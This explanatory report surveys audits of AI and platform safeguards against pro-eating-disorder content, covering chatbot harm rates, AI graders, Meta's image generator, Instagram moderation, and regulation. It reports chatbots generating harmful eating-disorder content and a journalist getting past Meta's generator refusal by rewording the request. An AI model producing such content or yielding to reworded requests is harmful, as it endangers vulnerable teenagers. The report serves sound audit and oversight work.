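Researchers can learn more by testing the same system with and without its outer layer of safeguards. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) compared the public apps of Gemini and ChatGPT with the more basic versions available to software developers. Gemini gave harmful answers in 67% of attempts through its app and 62% through the developer version, so the app's extra safeguards added essentially no protection. ChatGPT's rate was lower in the app (38% against 62%), but the app often ran a different model, which could also explain the difference. Meta AI, which could be tested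 only as an app, gave harmful answers in just 5% of attempts because a classifier stopped most requests before the model could answer.

That audit covered only text and included one eating-disorder example, in which the developer version of ChatGPT wrote a justification for severe food restriction in two of six attempts. Researchers could measure how much an output classifier contributes by making a similar comparison for images, if the company let them use the same generator without the classifier.

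CCDH has tested ChatGPT's written answers again. According to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*, more than half of 1,200 prompts led to harmful content, including encouragement of disordered eating.

Researchers often use another AI model to grade the answers in tests this large. Wang and colleagues compared their AI grader with a clinician on 628 judgements about eating-disorder risk in text. The grader agreed with the clinician 74% of the time, rated the risk lower in 18% of cases and rated it higher in only 7%. An audit that relied on this grader would therefore make chatbots look safer than the clinician thought they were. Some of the difference may reflect the standards of the one clinician in the comparison.

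Auditors have tracked sexualised images much more closely than pro-eating-disorder ones. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a study of 20,000 images made by Grok on X. About half showed people in minimal clothing. When the organisation checked again about two weeks later, the share had fallen below 10%, which suggested that X had added safeguards. Repeating the same kind of check for thinspiration would show whether a company's promised fix had worked.

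### Adverts made with Meta's image generator

The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Approves Harmful Teen Ads with Images from its Own AI Tool* tested the safeguards on Meta's image generator and then those on Facebook's adverts. In January 2024 the group's researchers used the generator to make pictures for adverts that broke Meta's rules, on topics including drugs, gambling and eating disorders. They submitted the adverts to Facebook for an audience aged 13 to 17, and Facebook approved each one within minutes. The researchers cancelled the adverts before they could run.

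The eating-disorder advert showed a very thin young woman with visible ribs, and its text directed viewers to pro-eating-disorder accounts for inspiration. Facebook had rejected an earlier version with a different picture of her, warning that it might create negative self-perception. So Meta had a relevant rule, and its review system sometimes applied it. But the system approved the new version, and did so again both times the researchers resubmitted it over the next week.

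An output classifier could understandably miss this picture without a caption. But the advert reviewer approved the advert even though it had the text, the information that the audience was teenagers, and a Meta AI logo on the image. Giving a filter more context therefore doesn't ensure that it will catch such images.

The test doesn't measure how often Meta makes this mistake, since it included only one topic related to eating disorders and no harmless adverts for comparison. The reviewer also seemed inconsistent, because it rejected an alcohol advert, then approved the identical advert a day later. Meta didn't respond to the group's request for comment.

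When a journalist tried to recreate the eating-disorder picture, Meta's generator refused the original request but produced similar images from a reworded one (Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Approves Disgusting Pro-Anorexia and Drug Ads Targeted at Teens*). This suggests that the block depended on the wording of the request, since an output classifier that recognised such images should have blocked them however the request was worded.

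In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that hundreds of adverts containing child sexual abuse imagery had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. The law defines that material far more clearly than it defines thinspiration, and Meta's rules plainly banned it, so vague definitions can't explain every failure in Meta's advert review.

### Meta's study of what teenagers saw

A platform can study its own users in ways that outsiders can't. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of Instagram in an article that Deccan Chronicle published as *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

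Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually reviewed a sample of what they had seen over three months. It looked for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which prominently showed certain body parts, judged body types, or related to disordered eating or negative body image. These posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 most dissatisfied teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether the posts or the dissatisfaction came first, because teenagers who already felt bad might have looked for such posts.

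Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. That content covered several topics, with fight videos among the examples, so the figure doesn't show how often the tools miss eating-disorder imagery in particular. Meta had built the tools to find violations of its rules, and these posts were allowed. The posts also weren't specifically AI-generated.

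So the tools may have been working as Meta designed them to. The researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising" because Meta had only recently begun building a detector for this kind of content. A Meta spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers.

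### When a rule exists but enforcement is weak

In 2023, Reset Tech's *Evaluation of Instagram's Processes for Risks to Minors* tested how Instagram handled posts that clearly broke its rules. The test began with 125 posts promoting restrictive eating disorders. The researchers checked each post against Instagram's rules, and a clinical psychologist confirmed that each one could harm young people.

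Instagram removed none of the eating-disorder posts in the first two weeks. The researchers then reported all of them, and 10.4% disappeared over the next two weeks. None received a warning label. In a parallel test with 119 posts promoting suicide or self-harm, 29.4% disappeared after being reported. Combining both groups into a single self-harm category would give a removal rate of about 20% and hide the much weaker response to eating-disorder posts.

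These figures don't show how much banned content Instagram catches overall, because the researchers started with posts that were still online and so had already escaped moderation. Owners may have deleted some of the posts that disappeared, which would make Instagram's own removal rate lower. Still, people had pointed out every post to the company by the end of the test, so the poor response can't be blamed entirely on software that failed to notice them.

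Detectors can also get worse without maintenance. Horwitz reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Meta's safety staff had warned within the previous year that the company had failed to maintain its automated systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. According to internal documents, Meta therefore couldn't reliably keep its promise to exclude posts that glorify eating disorders from teenagers' recommendations.

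Meta's spokesman said the company had since fixed problems with its restrictions on search terms. His statement didn't address the warning about the detectors. He also disputed an outside report, mentioned in the same article, that rated only 8 of 47 Instagram safety features completely effective.

The vocabulary and style of pro-eating-disorder material change, so a detector that works at launch can miss more of it each year even if its code stays the same. Detection can also get worse when a new version of the image generator changes what the pictures look like. A company that tests its output classifier only once won't notice either decline.

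### Do companies publish a separate figure?

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which describes the model's risks and safety tests, gives only an overall self-harm figure, with no separate result for eating disorders. OpenAI may have tested eating disorders separately without publishing the result, but outsiders can't check.

A separate failure rate for eating-disorder prompts would need to be based on many prompts, because a system with no failures in a test of 50 could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. The company would also need to report how many images each safeguard blocked.

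Some outside evaluators treat eating disorders as their own category. Robbie Torney told the US Senate that Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory had tested chatbots using accounts set up to look like teenagers' (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). The tests covered eating disorders separately from self-harm. Wang and colleagues describe MPACT-ED, a benchmark of eating-disorder conversations written by clinicians. Human evaluators check whether a chatbot notices the risk and judges its severity correctly. Both projects assess conversations rather than images, but they show that scoring eating disorders separately is practical.

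Companies can respond to tests of chatbots with changes that don't affect their image filters. In August 2025 Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing eating disorders with teenagers and direct them to professional help, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). This might stop a teenager from asking the chatbot for thinspiration, but it wouldn't help a classifier recognise a harmful picture made from an innocent-looking request, and it doesn't protect adults.

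### What regulators can reach

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But if someone makes a picture with a chatbot outside the Act, Ofcom can use that power only once the picture is posted on a service the Act covers, after the output classifier has already missed it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo an independent annual audit. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Act in May 2024, partly over the protection of minors on Facebook and Instagram. The Act's requirements can apply to an image generator built into a large platform, but without a detailed list of harms to work from, an auditor may check that a company has assessed the general risk without testing how well its filter recognises thinspiration.

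Pressure from regulators can produce quick but limited changes. TikTok banned a popular hashtag linked to extreme thinness in 2025 after European regulators raised concerns, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that content promoting unhealthy eating persisted. The following year, CCDH found that YouTube was still recommending eating-disorder videos to simulated teenage accounts and that protections varied by region, according to OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026). Both cases concerned how a platform spread content, which regulation can address more easily than how a separate generator made it.

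Canada may cover chatbots more directly under Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. Steel and colleagues explain that the bill would set separate safety duties for consumer chatbots. The company behind a chatbot could then be responsible before anyone posts a picture, but the bill's effect on image filters would depend on how the regulator interprets its harm categories.

American laws on frontier AI are aimed at dangers other than pro-eating-disorder imagery. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Thinspiration could contribute to many separate illnesses over several years without meeting that definition. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harms from the most capable models.

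Evaluators who work inside AI companies could, in principle, see which safeguard blocked each picture. But a group like METR, which specialises in the risks of increasingly autonomous AI, would have little reason to examine pictures of thin bodies unless a company asked it to. It would also need people with clinical knowledge.

Lawsuits could also lead to independent oversight. A proposed $18 billion settlement with Meta would include it, along with time limits and stronger age checks for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. The final agreement would determine whether the overseer had the power to examine eating-disorder detection.

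### Who audits the categories?

An auditor can test a filter against its policy's list of harms or examine whether the list itself is adequate. To test the filter, the auditor collects pictures that the policy bans and counts how many get through. To examine the list, the auditor needs evidence of harm from other sources, such as clinicians' judgements or users' complaints, and checks how much of it the list covers.

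These audits can give opposite impressions of the same system. Suppose 1,000 delivered or blocked pictures promote eating disorders, but the company's policy describes only 300 of them. If the filter catches 270 of those 300 and none of the others, a test against the policy gives it a recall of 90%. A test against all the harmful pictures gives it 27%:

recall on all harmful pictures = share covered by the policy × recall on covered pictures

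Improving the classifier could raise the result to 30% at most. To exceed that, the company would need to expand the policy and train the filter to recognise the newly covered pictures.

Most of the audits described here accept an existing list of what counts as harmful. Steel and colleagues tested six of the seven harm categories in the Canadian bill, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons, but didn't ask whether the bill had chosen the right categories. Reset Tech used only posts that broke Instagram's rules. This made it hard for Instagram to argue that the posts were acceptable, but it also excluded any harmful posts that the rules allowed.

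Meta's internal study came closer to auditing the list, because its researchers looked for posts that might harm teenagers whether or not the rules banned them. This approach let them find many posts that the existing tools missed. The study was confidential, and the public learned of it only because Reuters obtained it.

Meta's own advisory council on eating disorders and body image had already told the company that its rules left a gap, and had urged it to limit how much fitness and beauty content teenagers saw. Such advisers can identify a missing category, but the company decides whether to add it.

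Ofcom is more independent, and its proposal on body stigma shows that its regular reviews can lead to a new category. But Ofcom reviews the law's categories, not the private lists that companies use to train their filters. Wang and colleagues avoided those lists by grading chatbots against the risks that Winecoff and Klyman had identified with clinicians. Researchers could judge images the same way, though they would first have to turn those broad risks into rules that people can apply consistently.

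An independent audit should also check whether a list is too broad, so auditors would need to consult artists, people in recovery and naturally thin people as well as clinicians.
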